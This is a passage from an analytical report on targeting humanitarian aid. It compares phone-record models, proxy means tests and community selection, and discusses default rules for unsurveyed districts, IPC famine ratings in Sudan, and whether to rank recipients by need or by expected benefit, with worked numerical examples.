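| Random selection | 79% | 0.00 | Nothing |

The proxy means test was far more accurate, but this was close to a best case because its 45 items were fitted to fresh data from the same area. Phone records did much worse than in Togo's national simulation, but this area was small and fairly uniform, and the test included households without usable records. Community selection also did much worse than in the Indonesian experiment, where it was nearly as accurate as the proxy means test. The villagers may have been considering something other than consumption, since they favoured widows and widowers here too. Adding phone records to the proxy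 means test did not improve it, although combining phone records with survey data had helped in Afghanistan.

Cost can change which method is best. The researchers used Hanna and Olken's welfare formula to express each method's gain as a share of the gain from selecting recipients perfectly at no cost. With $5 million and 100,000 households to screen in Bangladesh, the proxy means test would leave $229 per recipient and achieve 58.5% of that gain, while phone records would leave $236 but achieve only 45.1%.

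In Togo, with the same budget, twice as many households and interviews at $4 each, phone records scored 68.1% and interviews 65.7%. Payments were only about 5% higher with phone records ($82 rather than $78), so the two methods must have been almost equally good on this measure before costs. This is surprising because phone records missed 50% of the poor, while interviews missed 37%. Phone records may have made fewer mistakes about the very poorest people, who count most in the formula.

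The choice between phone records and proxy means tests depends on the budget per household screened. With interviews at $4 each, phone records were the better choice below $15 per household in Bangladesh and below $51 in Togo. Of 95 countries' cash assistance budgets, 10 were under the lower threshold and 19 were between the two. The other 66 were above both, where proxy means tests were the better choice.

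Using phone records also speeds up aid, which matters in an emergency. *Using machine learning and mobile phone data*, by J-PAL, a research network that tests anti-poverty programmes, reports that a 2025 pilot in Mzuzu, Malawi, cut the time to deliver aid from nine months to three and a half, and operating costs by 40%. These figures don't show whether the 12,800 households that received money were the poorest in the city.

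### How quickly the models go out of date

Selection from phone records can become less accurate over time, as people change how they use their phones and families become richer or poorer. The Togo researchers trained a model on the 2018–2019 survey and tested it on people interviewed in 2020. When the model or the phone data were about 18 months old, the share of selected people who were actually poor fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, a relative drop of 10 to 14%. That cancels most of the advantage over geographic selection. Some of the loss may come from differences between the surveys, since the older one was done in person across the whole country and the newer one by phone in poor rural cantons. Old records also leave people out, because 21% of the phone numbers in the 2020 survey had not been on the network in 2019.

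Proxy means tests also become less accurate over time. *Moving targets* (Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock, 2023) studied this with national surveys from six countries, and the Bangladesh paper cites its estimate of an average loss of 9 percentage points a year. At that rate, the proxy means test's 13-point lead in Togo's national simulation would disappear in about a year and a half if the phone model were kept up to date. The comparison is rough, but registries that depend on mass surveys go 3.7 years between updates on average, so a new phone model could well be more accurate than an old registry, though less accurate than a new one.

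Retraining on the same kind of survey does not solve the problem of sudden shocks, because housing and assets barely change when a family's welfare collapses. The World Bank found that a more sophisticated algorithm does not help either. Phone records might do better, because phone use can change within days. But the rural Novissi model was trained to predict a proxy means test, which itself relies partly on assets, and its training data had no examples of how calls and payments change when a family loses its income. To collect such examples, interviewers would have to survey the same subscribers before and after a shock, and the four-country study had only one round of interviews in each country.

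## What an allocation rule does with places that have no data

An allocation system needs a default rule for districts that interviewers cannot reach. It can drop them from the list, guess their wealth or set money aside for them. This choice can matter more than the model does. In the Afghan study of phone records, a method that was nearly as good as a survey when it ranked households without phones first was barely better than guessing when it ranked them last.

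If designers don't write a rule for missing data, their software applies its own default. Pandas, a widely used data library for Python, puts missing values at the end of a sorted list and skips them when it adds up a column, unless the programmer changes the settings. If a ministry uses it to sort districts from most to least needy, the unmeasured districts come last, and the national total leaves them out.

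### Six defaults in one example

Suppose wealth is scored from 0 to 100, the average district scores 50, and a government can afford to help one of three districts. Interviewers have surveyed district B, but the government has only a satellite model's estimates for A and C. Predictions based on weaker data shrink more towards the average. In this example, the satellite estimates are 30% as far from the average as the district's true score, and the survey-based estimate is 90% as far.

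| District | True wealth | Surveyed | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | No | 50 − 0.3 × 30 = 41 |
| B | 30 | Yes | 50 − 0.9 × 20 = 32 |
| C | 60 | No | 50 + 0.3 × 10 = 53 |

District A should come first because it is the poorest, but whether it does depends on the default. For the "worst plausible case", the table uses the bottom of a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time, assuming normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 15 points for A and C and 4 for B.

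| Default for A and C | Value given to A | Value given to C | First to get aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | None | None | B |
| Rank them last | Below B | Below B | B |
| Assign the average | 50 | 50 | B |
| Use the model's prediction | 41 | 53 | B |
| Assume the worst plausible case | 16 | 28 | A |
| Reserve a share of aid | Not ranked | Not ranked | B, plus A or C from the reserve |

When money is short, a district is likely to get nothing whether analysts rank it last or leave it out. Leaving it out also shrinks the appeal for funds, because only districts on the list count towards the total need that a government reports to donors.

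A programme that serves the poorest fifth of districts will never choose one it has marked as average, so the seemingly neutral default of assigning the average excludes every unmeasured district. The model's prediction is better because it separates A from C, but it still ranks A behind B.

Under the worst plausible case, B's value is 25, so A comes first and C last, which is the right order. If the system instead assumed the worst imaginable case, A and C would both get a wealth of 0 and go ahead of B, although C is richer than average.

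Reserving a share of the budget for unmeasured districts limits the damage from a bad guess. A government that reserves 10% takes at most 10% of its budget away from places it knows are poor. It still needs some way to choose among the unmeasured districts, and the money only helps if someone can deliver the aid, which is often impossible where fighting keeps interviewers out, because the same fighting stops food convoys.

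### How unequal shrinkage hides the poorest districts

District A looks richer than B because its estimate shrinks more toward 50. Even if A had a wealth of 0, its estimate would be 50 − 0.3 × 50 = 35, still above B's 32. Leaving random error aside, no unsurveyed district could be estimated as poorer than B.

An alternative is to rank districts by their chance of being extremely poor, say below 25. With normal errors, this chance depends on how many standard deviations the estimate lies above the line:

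A: (25 − 41) / 15 = −1.07, a chance of 14%

B: (25 − 32) / 4 = −1.75, a chance of 4%

This ranking puts A first. Of every 100 districts that look like A, about 14 are below the line, compared with 4 of every 100 that look like B. Although A's estimate is higher than B's, A is more likely to be below the line because its range of possible values is much wider.

B is still probably the poorer district. From what the government knows, the chance that A is poorer is only 28%. A system whose objective is to serve districts with the lowest possible average wealth should pick B. Ranking districts by their chance of being extremely poor suits a different objective, reaching as many extremely poor districts as possible. That ranking also depends on where the poverty line is set, and B comes first at any line above 28.7. At 30, for example, the chance of being below the line is 23% for A and 31% for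 B.

The stated uncertainty also has to be about right. If C's uncertainty is 15, its chance of being below 25 is 3%, slightly lower than B's chance. If analysts put the uncertainty at 20, C's chance rises to 8%, and C goes ahead of B despite its true wealth of 60. Overstating uncertainty sends aid to places that aren't poor, because a wide enough range makes any district look as if it might be destitute. Understating it brings back the original problem. Ranking districts by their chance of being below 25 puts A ahead of B and B ahead of C only if the uncertainty for unsurveyed districts is between about 9 and 16 points.

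Where analysts have surveys, they can test the stated uncertainty by checking whether 90% of the true values fall inside the 90% ranges. They cannot run this test in A, an unsurveyed war zone. The African wealth map had a typical uncertainty of around 9 points in surveyed neighbourhoods. If designers used that figure for A, its chance would fall below 4% and B would go first again.

### Bounds, regret and worst cases

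Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, developed methods for making decisions when the data leave a quantity partly unknown. He first works out the lowest and highest values consistent with the data, before assuming anything about the missing part.

In the earlier survey of 100 people, interviewers found 24 poor people among the 78 they reached. The poverty rate is therefore between 24%, if none of the 22 missing people are poor, and 46%, if all of them are. In general, if a survey covers a share c of the population and finds a poverty rate p among those it reaches, the true rate lies between cp and cp + (1 − c). The gap between the bounds equals the share of people missed, so interviewing more people of the kind already reached does not narrow it.

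If we assume that the missing people are at least as likely to be poor as the others, the range narrows to 31–46%. Both this range and the wider one contain the true rate of 40%. But bounds are often too wide to settle a decision, and for a district with no survey they run from 0 to 100%.

Decision theorists have several rules for choosing when a quantity is known only as a range. Suppose district B has 3,000 poor people, and unsurveyed district A has between 1,000 and 8,000. The budget can reach every poor person in one district or be split between the two.

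*Worst-case optimisation* picks the option whose worst possible result is best. If the objective is to maximise the number of poor people reached, it picks B, which guarantees reaching 3,000 rather than 1,000. If the objective is to minimise the number of poor people left without aid, it picks A, because choosing A leaves out B's 3,000, while choosing B could leave out 8,000. When the total number of poor people is known, the two objectives always give the same answer, because reaching the most people also leaves out the fewest. When the total is unknown, they can give opposite answers, so a designer who adds "plan for the worst case" to an objective needs to check which worst case it means.

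*Minimax regret* avoids this problem. Regret is how much less a choice achieves than the best choice would have, and the rule minimizes the largest possible regret. Giving the whole budget to A risks a regret of 2,000 people, if A turns out to have only 1,000 poor people, while giving it all to B risks a regret of 5,000. If a share x of the budget goes to A, the two possible regrets are 2,000x and 5,000(1 − x). The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at x = 5/7, so A gets about 71% of the budget and the largest possible regret falls to about 1,430 people. These figures are the same whether the system counts people reached or people left out.

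Minimax regret therefore gives a formal reason for splitting aid between measured and unmeasured places. But it does not account for how likely each value is. If A really has 2,000 poor people, the split reaches about 2,290 people, while giving everything to B would reach 3,000. The rule also depends entirely on the ends of the range. If nothing is known about A and any number from 0 to 10,000 is possible, it would still give A 70% of the budget. An agency that followed it in dozens of unmeasured districts would take a great deal of aid from places it knows are poor. The rule works better when analysts can first use prices, displacement or neighbouring surveys to rule out the extremes.

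### How the hunger scale treats weak evidence

The IPC scale has written defaults for missing data. Under its 20% rule, an area gets the most severe phase that at least 20% of its people are in or above. An area with 19% of its people in phase 3 (crisis) or worse is therefore in phase 2, while one with 20% is in phase 3, which means it urgently needs help.

An area meets the thresholds for famine when at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of children are acutely malnourished by weight for height, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from hunger, alone or combined with disease. The IPC's *Technical Manual Version 3.1* (2021) also sets out how much evidence each rating needs.

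| Rating | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Famine | Reliable direct evidence on all three outcomes, plus four other pieces |
| Famine likely | Somewhat reliable evidence on two outcomes, plus four other pieces |
| Any phase below famine, where access is very limited | Rapid, rougher evidence on two outcomes, plus two other pieces |
| No rating, grey on the map | Evidence falls short of the minimum |
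| No rating, white on the map | Nobody has analysed the area |

"Famine likely" is now usually called "famine with reasonable evidence". The IPC (2025) applies this rating when there is clear evidence that an area has passed two of the three famine thresholds and analysts reasonably judge that it has probably passed the third. In areas that outsiders can barely enter, rough data can support even a full famine rating if they cover all three outcomes, and a committee of independent experts can find famine likely from a large body of indirect evidence.

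These rules let analysts rate a besieged town without a proper survey, but a computer could easily misinterpret the results. Under the manual, analysts should not publish population tables for areas with limited access. A system that ranks districts by the number of people in crisis would then have a severe rating but no number for these areas, and many programs would treat the blank as zero. People in an area shown in grey on the map could also be anywhere from comfortable to starving.

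The evidence rules can also keep a rating down. In August 2025, analysts judged that 40% of households in North Gaza were in catastrophe, the household version of phase 5. That is twice the share required for famine. They put the area in phase 4 and gave no malnutrition rating because they had too little evidence (IPC Famine Review Committee, 2025). The missing rating was probably one reason they did not put the area in phase 5.

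Publishing such rules in advance makes them easier to defend. In 2025 The JC, a British newspaper, repeated a claim that the IPC had lowered its malnutrition threshold from 30% to 15% for Gaza. The IPC denied this. Its 2021 manual already allowed a 15% cut-off for "famine likely" when analysts had only arm measurements, which give different malnutrition rates from weight-for-height measurements.

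### Sudan in 2026

In September 2025, analysts found famine in the Sudanese towns of El Fasher and Kadugli. They thought conditions in Dilling, another besieged town, were similar to Kadugli's, but lacked the data to classify it, according to the IPC's *Sudan* (2025). A programme that served only areas classified as in famine would have left Dilling out.

The same analysis named 20 other areas at risk of famine, but not Um Baru or Kernoi in North Darfur. In December, surveys found that 52.9% of young children in Um Baru and 34% in Kernoi were acutely malnourished, both above the famine threshold for malnutrition. The IPC's *Famine threshold for acute malnutrition surpassed in two more North Darfur localities* (2026) reported this as an alert, which does not count as a classification under the IPC's rules. The review committee added that restricted access had prevented it from classifying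 the areas where analysts had earlier projected famine, although the evidence suggested that famine conditions were continuing.

By October 2026, new surveys had found malnutrition rates of 38% and 30.8% in two camps in Eastern Jebel Marra, according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). That area was not on the latest list of places at risk either. Conditions had changed since analysts drew up the lists. People fled El Fasher after it fell in October 2025, and a severe drought followed in 2026. The lists may have been reasonable when they came out, but an allocation system that treated every unlisted area as safe would have been wrong twice within about a year.

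The main analysis for 2026 covered 195 local areas and displacement sites. For 79 of them, analysts kept the previous rating because they judged that conditions had barely changed. They updated the ratings for another 60 using indirect evidence. They had new data for only 32, and inferred ratings for the other 24 from similar areas nearby. The IPC's *Sudan* (2026) reports that 19.5 million people were in phase 3 or worse between February and May.

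For June to September, when food is normally scarcest, analysts could make projections for only the 56 areas with new or inferred data. The published total of people in crisis fell to 5.6 million, even though the share in those areas rose from 60% to 67%. The national estimate depends almost entirely on the default used for the other 139 areas, where about 14.5 million people were in crisis in the spring.

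| Default for the 139 areas | People in crisis, June to September |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 5.6 million |
| Keep the spring figure | About 20 million |
| Assume the same rate as in the other 56 | About 32 million |

The highest figure is probably too high, since the 56 areas were already worse off than the rest in the spring. The lowest is certainly too low as a national total, and the IPC warns readers against comparing it with the earlier one. ICPAC's *Sudan Acute Food Insecurity Analysis* (2026), a regional dashboard page, also gives the lowest figure, 5,574,078 people, for Sudan. The page lists both the 8.3 million people analysed and the country's population of 47.5 million, so a careful reader can see that the count covers only part of the country. But a program that collected only the headline count would record that hunger in Sudan had fallen by more than two-thirds.

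The areas without projections included El Obeid and Bara in North Kordofan, where the IPC expected conflict and displacement to make conditions dire. In May, WFP/FAO/UNICEF's *Risk of Famine persists* (2026) said the analysis had identified no areas in famine. This was accurate, but the review committee had little data from the areas that worried it most, so the lack of a famine rating was weak evidence against famine.

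Copying a neighbouring area's rating, as analysts did for 24 areas, makes sense only if the two areas are alike in the ways that matter. In Pibor county, South Sudan, the western part held about three-quarters of the population and had better data, but the IPC Famine Review Committee (2020) refused to extend the western results to the east, where people lived differently and faced different floods and fighting. A model that fills gaps using nearby places would extend them automatically.

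An agency can also recognise that a place needs help without inventing a number. The November edition of FAO's *Countries requiring external assistance for food* (2026) lists 41 countries, including Ethiopia, although its latest hunger estimates date from 2024. Another country has no recent data, but FAO includes it because war has disrupted markets and aid there. The list works well as a reminder to donors, but they can't use it to decide how to divide the money because it gives no quantities.

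### Cautious counts where data exist

Even when analysts have surveys, they must decide what to do if the results conflict. One indicator might suggest that 15% of an area's people are in crisis and another 40%. In *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* (2025), Lentz, Michelson and colleagues examined how IPC analysts resolve such conflicts, using nearly 10,000 area ratings from 2017 to 2023. The IPC had asked for an evaluation in 2021, according to the University of Illinois.

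The researchers found that ratings clustered below the threshold for phase 3, which an area reaches when 20% of its people are in crisis. About 46% more areas than expected had 15% of their people in crisis, and fewer than expected had 25% or 30%. Many donors suspected that analysts exaggerated hunger to attract money, but exaggeration should have produced a cluster just above the threshold.

For 1,849 of the ratings, the researchers also had the survey indicators that the analysts used. The analysts counted 226.9 million people in crisis or worse, counting some more than once because their areas were rated repeatedly. A simple average of the indicators gives 293.1 million. By that standard, the analysts missed more than one in five people in crisis or worse. Most of the shortfall had little to do with the 20% threshold, since only about 6.5% of it came from ratings near that line.

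Lentz and colleagues acknowledge that the average of the indicators isn't the truth. Local analysts may have good reasons to distrust an indicator, or may be allowing for expected aid. But dropping any single indicator did not change the result, and undercounting was more common than overcounting in 25 of the 27 national analyses. The researchers found no undercount in the more severe phases, 4 and above, so the problem may matter less for a programme that serves only the worst-off.

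The undercount was larger where the indicators disagreed more. In effect, analysts resolved doubt by choosing a lower number, perhaps because they feared that donors would accuse them of exaggerating. This is an unwritten default rule, and it is the opposite of assuming the worst plausible case. A model trained on IPC ratings would learn the same rule, so its predictions would tend to be too low where the indicators conflicted most. Testing the model against other IPC ratings would not reveal the error.

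### Incentives to withhold data

A default rule can also change how much data there is, because governments and armed groups often control whether interviewers can enter an area. Suppose local authorities want as much aid as possible, and a donor assumes that any unsurveyed district of 10,000 people has 5,000 poor residents. An authority with 2,000 poor residents will keep interviewers out, while one with 7,000 will invite them in. The unsurveyed districts will then have fewer poor residents than the donor assumed. Ranking by the chance of extreme poverty has a similar weakness. If the authorities in district C let their data deteriorate until the uncertainty passed 16 points, C would move ahead of B.

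If the donor instead assumes that unsurveyed districts have no need, every authority that wants aid has a reason to allow a survey. This is the best argument for a harsh default, and such a default could work when a ministry has merely been slow to share its registry.

A harsh default, which withholds aid from places without data, fails when an authority would rather hide hunger than receive help for it. Sudan's government did not endorse the December 2024 analysis that confirmed famine in five areas, according to the *GRFC 2025 September Update* (2025). An army that is starving a town has even less reason to let anyone measure the results. If it blocks the survey, it also blocks the aid, and the residents suffer for a decision they had no part in. Nutrition Insight's *Experts call for famine mortality measure overhaul* quotes researchers who warn that systems relying on hard-to-get data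 in wars "risk systematic under-recognition". Reliable death figures for some twentieth-century famines, including the one in Ukraine in the 1930s, appeared only decades later.

Designers therefore need to record both that data are missing and why. If a survey stopped because a donor cut its budget, local authorities had no say in the decision, so assuming substantial need doesn't reward anyone for withholding data. If an authority refused entry, the same assumption gives it a reason to keep refusing, mainly when it would control or tax the aid. An agency can weaken this incentive by keeping its estimate of need high but sending help through local volunteers, whom the review committee described as the main protection against famine in many parts of Sudan.

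Evidence outside the authority's control is better still. The IPC manual lets analysts measure people who have just arrived from a closed area, if they account for the journey. In November 2025, health workers measured the arms of displaced children in Sheikan, including new arrivals from Bara, and found that 28% were acutely malnourished. Six months later, analysts left Bara out of their projections for lack of data.

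Surveys of people who have fled an area can overstate or understate malnutrition there, because the journey makes children thinner but the weakest families may never leave. A January 2026 survey of people who had recently fled Dilling and Kadugli found 15.3% of children malnourished by weight for height, about half the famine threshold. Conditions in the two towns may have been better than analysts feared, or the people who escaped may have been healthier than those who stayed. For a system choosing between A and C, even such a rough figure would be more useful than assigning both districts the average.

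## Whether to aim aid at need or at expected benefit

For districts A and C, the government at least knew it was trying to estimate wealth, but a ranking can be based on other outcomes. A designer has to choose the outcome before deciding how much extra weight the worst-off should get, because the weights only multiply whatever the system measures. If a town with solid houses has run out of food, putting more weight on places with low asset wealth will push the town further down the list.

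A well-known example of a badly chosen outcome comes from American hospitals, which used a commercial algorithm to pick patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The algorithm ranked patients by how much their care was likely to cost. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues found that it predicted cost fairly accurately. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients picked for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. An aid model trained to predict past aid spending would have a similar fault, because agencies spend most in the places they can reach.

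### Four measures of need

The four most obvious measures of need are asset wealth, consumption, food intake and the risk of death. They can give different results for the same family, such as a hypothetical family of herders who live in a tent and own 40 goats when a drought begins.

| Measure | Before the drought | Goats dying, family sells some to buy food | No goats left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset index without livestock | Very low | Very low | Very low |
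| Consumption | Moderate | Moderate | Very low |
| Food intake | Adequate | Adequate | Too little |
| Risk of death | Low | Rising | High |

The International Wealth Index doesn't count livestock, so it would rank this family among the poorest even in a good year and would not change when the family lost its herd. An index that included goats would fall as the herd shrank, while there was still time to save part of it. It would still miss a wage earner's illness or a jump in food prices.

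Consumption is closer to how people live, but it can hold steady for months while a family sells its animals or borrows, and a hospital bill can even raise it. An asset index is cheaper to collect but is a poor substitute, as the mismatch between the two measures in Sri Lanka showed.

Food intake responds faster and fits the goal of relieving hunger. But it misses people who are eating but have no clean water or are under bombardment. People may also report fewer meals if they think their answers will determine who gets aid.

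The risk of death is probably the measure closest to what the principle of impartiality calls "the most urgent cases of distress". But deaths are too rare to be a reliable way to rank small places. At the famine threshold of two deaths a day per 10,000 people, a village of 1,000 would average six deaths a month. At half that rate it would average three, and chance could easily produce either number in a given month. Counts of past deaths also come too late to help the people who died, and they leave out families who have lost their livelihood but are in no immediate danger.

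An agency that wants to prevent famine deaths shouldn't use the same outcome as a ministry that wants to reduce long-term poverty, even if both say they help "the neediest".

### The case for each aim

Once designers have chosen an outcome, they can rank people by how badly off they would be without aid (need) or by how much the aid would improve their situation (benefit).

People who favour benefit argue that the point of aid is to improve lives. If the same grant would raise one family's consumption by $400 and another's by $250, giving it to the second family raises consumption by $150 less. Business training is wasted on someone who can't run a business. Doctors face a similar choice when they decide whether to give scarce treatment to the sickest patients or to those most likely to recover.

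People who favour need argue that the worst-off have the strongest claim to help, even if others would gain more from it. Some gain less because they are old, disabled or shut out of local markets, so ranking by benefit would penalise them a second time. Need is also easier to explain. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) accepts that there can be strong moral reasons to put need first, and adds that benefit is much harder to estimate than need. Actual programmes often lean towards need, as Liu, Ling and Lin found for China's main welfare scheme in *Who Is Prioritized?* (2026).

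An objective can also combine the two. Write Y for a household's consumption without aid, Δ for its gain and W for a formula that turns consumption into welfare. Aid then adds:

W(Y + Δ) − W(Y) ≈ W′(Y) × Δ

W′(Y) is the value of an extra dollar to someone whose consumption is Y. A designer who wants to favour poorer people sets it higher for them. Ranking by benefit alone amounts to giving everyone the same W′. Ranking by need alone ignores Δ, the gain from aid, but this does no harm if everyone gains about the same amount.

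### Cash transfers in Kenya

*Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the people who gain most from aid are also the worst-off. It used a trial across 653 villages in western Kenya. GiveDirectly, which Niehaus co-founded, gave about $1,000, or about 75% of a typical household's yearly spending, to every household with a thatched roof in randomly chosen villages.

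Interviewers surveyed 4,749 eligible households before the transfers and again 9 to 31 months after the scheduled start. A model used 16 simple facts about each household, such as its size, livestock and meals eaten the day before, to predict its consumption without the money and how much the money would raise it. Each household's prediction came from a model trained on other households, so its own result could not influence the prediction.

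They then split the sample in half in two ways. The "most deprived" half had the lowest predicted consumption per person, and the "most impacted" half had the largest predicted gain for the whole household. Only 26% of the most impacted half were also in the most deprived half. Amounts in the table are in dollars adjusted for Kenyan prices, in which the transfer is worth $1,871.

| | Most deprived half | Most impacted half |
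|---|---|---|
| Yearly consumption per person without the money | $503 | $911 |
| Gain in the household's yearly consumption | $247 | $405 |
| People in the household | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Widows among those interviewed | 36% | 12% |

The gain was 64% larger in the most impacted half, but the difference is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from $268 in favour of the most impacted half to $31 in favour of the most deprived. The differences for assets and income were smaller and could easily be due to chance.

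Household size explains much of the pattern. Every household got the same amount, but the most impacted ones had twice as many people to use it. Dividing the gains by household size reverses the order, with a little over $80 per person in the most deprived half and a little under $70 in the most impacted half. The household total is the right figure for a programme that pays per household, since it measures what each grant achieves. But many agencies give rations or cash per person, and for them the conflict between need and benefit could be much smaller.

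How much need and benefit conflict also depends on the outcome measured. On an index of skipped meals and days without food, the most deprived half gained at least as much as the most impacted half. When Haushofer and colleagues measured the total value of food the household consumed, the most impacted half gained about twice as much as the most deprived half. They consider the household total more appropriate because payments were per household. An agency that wants nobody to go to bed hungry has good reason to prefer the index, and would then barely have to choose between need and benefit.

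If a system combines the two aims, the best choice of recipients depends on how much more a dollar is worth to poorer people. The researchers worked out which half of the households would be best to pay under several settings of this value. The table gives each setting as the value of an extra dollar to someone at the most deprived half's average consumption, relative to its value to someone at the most impacted half's average.

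| Relative value of a dollar to the most deprived | Chosen households that are among the most deprived | Chosen households that are among the most impacted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal) | 26% | 100% |
| 1.2 | 43% | 79% |
| 1.5 | 54% | 68% |
| 21 | 91% | 35% |
| About 450 | 96% | 29% |

Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) conclude in the published version that targeting only by deprivation is unattractive unless preferences are "extremely redistributive". This holds if the question is whether the best list would contain only the most deprived households, but an agency need not be extremely egalitarian to favour the poor. If it had to choose between the two halves, then based on the averages it should choose the most deprived half once a dollar was worth about 1.6 times as much to them (405 divided by 247). Under Hanna and Olken's welfare formula, a dollar would be worth about six times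 as much to them.

The case against aiming aid at need looked much stronger in the 2022 working paper than in the published version. Under the most redistributive setting, only 36% of the households chosen in the working paper were among the most deprived, compared with 96% in the published version. The later figure is far more plausible, since a planner who values a dollar 450 times as much when it goes to a poorer household should almost never give it to anyone else.

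The results come from a peaceful area during steady economic growth, where families could invest a large one-off grant. Families in a besieged town would have little to invest in, so the model's predictions might not hold there. The researchers also warn that widows and households with few working-age adults seem to gain less, so paying whoever gains most could deepen inequality. Giving these households longer or additional help might be better than passing them over.

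### Five trials compared

*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2025) uses data from five randomised trials to compare targeting people by need with targeting them by expected benefit. One trial gave large grants to very poor families in India and tracked their spending. The others tested job training in the United States, smaller school classes in Tennessee, acupuncture for headaches and a liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery.

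In most of the trials, worse-off people tended to gain more, the opposite of the Kenyan pattern for consumption. But gains varied widely among people with the same level of need, and the relationship between need and gain was rarely statistically significant.

Sharma and Wilder then trained models to predict who would gain most, using only facts known before treatment. Ranking by predicted gain clearly beat ranking by need in the Tennessee schools. In the other four trials, the results were too uncertain to show which ranking was better. In the Indian grants trial, the one most like humanitarian aid, ranking by need did at least as well as ranking by predicted gain at every level of added bias, even when everyone's welfare counted equally.

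They also tested what would happen if predictions were much better, by letting the system rank people using their actual results from the trial. Ranking by benefit then did better than ranking by need in all five trials. This probably overstates what a better model could achieve, because a person's result includes luck, such as a good harvest, that no one could have predicted.

Finally, they made the data less reliable by removing some people who had done well with treatment and some who had done badly without it. For the Indian grants, they calculated how much more weight a policymaker would have to give a family needier than 75% of the sample, compared with one needier than 25%, before ranking by need was the better choice.

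| Data removed | Extra weight at which ranking by need wins |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 70 times |
| 20% | About 9 times |
| 30% | About 3 times |
| 40% | None needed |

Sharma and Wilder conclude that poor predictions are a bigger obstacle to ranking by benefit than either biased data or a preference for helping the worst-off. They point out that they judge each method only by its effect on people's welfare, so someone who believes the neediest have a right to come first could accept all their findings and still rank by need.

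### Estimating benefit in places without data

A survey can measure a family's need directly but not its benefit from aid, because no one can observe the same family both with and without aid. Researchers instead have to compare similar groups, one that gets aid and one that doesn't, usually in a randomised trial. In Kenya, this required interviewers to visit thousands of households and then find over 90% of them again for a second visit.

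Finding out who gains most takes even more data than finding the average gain. Suppose a trial estimates the average gain with a margin of error of $50. If researchers split the sample into two equal groups, the margin for each group rises to about $71 (50 × √2), and the margin for the difference between the groups is $100. They would need four times as many households to reduce the margin for the difference to $50.

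Models can also greatly overestimate benefit. When Haushofer and colleagues replaced their main method with ordinary regression, the regression predicted an average gain of $816 for the households it chose, but the actual gain was $354. Selecting the highest predictions also selects the largest overestimates, and the researchers could measure these only because they had trial data.

Niehaus and Suri (2024) point out in *Cash Transfers* that these trials are not spread evenly across the world. An objective based on benefit can therefore depend on data from measured places even more than one based on need. For the unsurveyed district A, an analyst can at least estimate wealth from satellite pictures or interviews with people who have left. To estimate how much cash would help there, the analyst has to use a result from a district with a trial. That result may be wrong for A, because whatever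 prevented a trial there can also change how much cash helps. For example, cash does little good if the shops are empty. If the designer instead counts only proven benefits, A gets a benefit of zero and goes last.

### Cost per person reached

Cost also affects how much good a budget can do. Suppose an agency has $1 million for $100 grants and must choose between two districts with 10,000 households each. Delivering a grant costs $25 in the district near the capital and $150 in the remote district, which is poorer and can be reached only by air. Serving a household therefore costs $125 near the capital and $250 in the remote district. The agency can't tell which households are poorest, so it picks them at random within the district. Each grant raises a household's yearly consumption by $60 near the capital and $70 in the remote district.

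| Objective | Near district | Remote district | Served first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the most households | 8,000 | 4,000 | Near |
| Reach the most poor households (60% and 95% are poor) | 4,800 | 3,800 | Near |
| Largest total gain in consumption | $480,000 | $280,000 | Near |
| Help the poorest district first | Less poor | Poorer | Remote |
| Largest weighted gain | $480,000 | $280,000 × weight | Remote if the weight is above 1.7 |

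Minimising the exclusion error leads to the same allocation as reaching as many poor households as possible. A system can therefore pursue this respectable goal and never serve the remote district, as long as delivery there stays expensive. But if the system ignores cost and serves the remote district first, 4,000 fewer households receive any aid.

Average costs can mislead when much of the expense is fixed. Suppose the agency could open a supply route to the remote district for $500,000, after which each household would cost $125. With $1 million it would still reach 4,000 households at an average of $250, but with $1.75 million it could reach all 10,000 at an average of $175. A system that assumes the average will stay at $250 would not account for this drop.

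"Cost per person reached" also does not measure how much each person gets. *Cash versus Kind* (McIntosh and Zeitlin, 2021) compared a child nutrition programme with cash transfers in 248 Rwandan villages. Neither the programme nor a cash transfer of the same cost, about $124 per household, improved the main child outcomes within a year. A larger transfer costing $517 modestly improved children's diets and growth. An agency minimising cost per person would have chosen the smaller transfer, reached about four times as many families with the same budget, and left child nutrition almost unchanged.

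McIntosh and Zeitlin also looked for households that would do better with cash than with the nutrition programme, or the reverse. They found large differences for any single outcome, but the households that did better on one outcome often did not do better on another. Matching the type of aid to each household would therefore help a funder with one narrow goal much more than a funder with several.

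### Two readings of impartiality

The principle requires aid to be given "on the basis of need alone". On a strict reading, need means how badly off people are, so the remote district comes first regardless of its delivery costs and smaller total gain. Agencies may still use evidence about benefit to choose what to send, such as food instead of cash.

On a broader reading, need means need for the aid on offer. A family that a food parcel can't help doesn't need one, however desperate the family is. The principle exists to relieve suffering, so an agency that could save 200 lives in one place or 100 equally endangered lives in another should go where it can save 200. The agency may then consider benefit and cost, because they determine how much distress its money relieves.

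The broader reading still doesn't justify ranking people by just any benefit a model can predict. The gains in Kenya were mostly in consumption, and the households that gained most were already better off than average. Raising total consumption is a different goal from relieving distress. The ban on discrimination also counts against such a ranking. The Kenyan model used facts such as whether the person interviewed was a widow, and ranking by its predicted gains would have shifted money away from widows. An agency that did this would be withholding aid from people partly because of who they are, even if it defended the ranking as a neutral calculation.

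The two readings agree more often if the system sorts places by severity first and uses benefit per dollar only to choose among places with the same severity. If the remote district is in IPC phase 4 and the near one is in phase 3, the remote district gets the money. If both are in phase 4, the near district gets it, because the same budget reaches twice as many households there. A strict reader would still object if conditions were worse in the remote district, since one phase can cover very different levels of hunger. If nobody has been able to rate the remote district, the result depends on the phase the default rule assigns it.

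## How the objective weighs degrees of poverty

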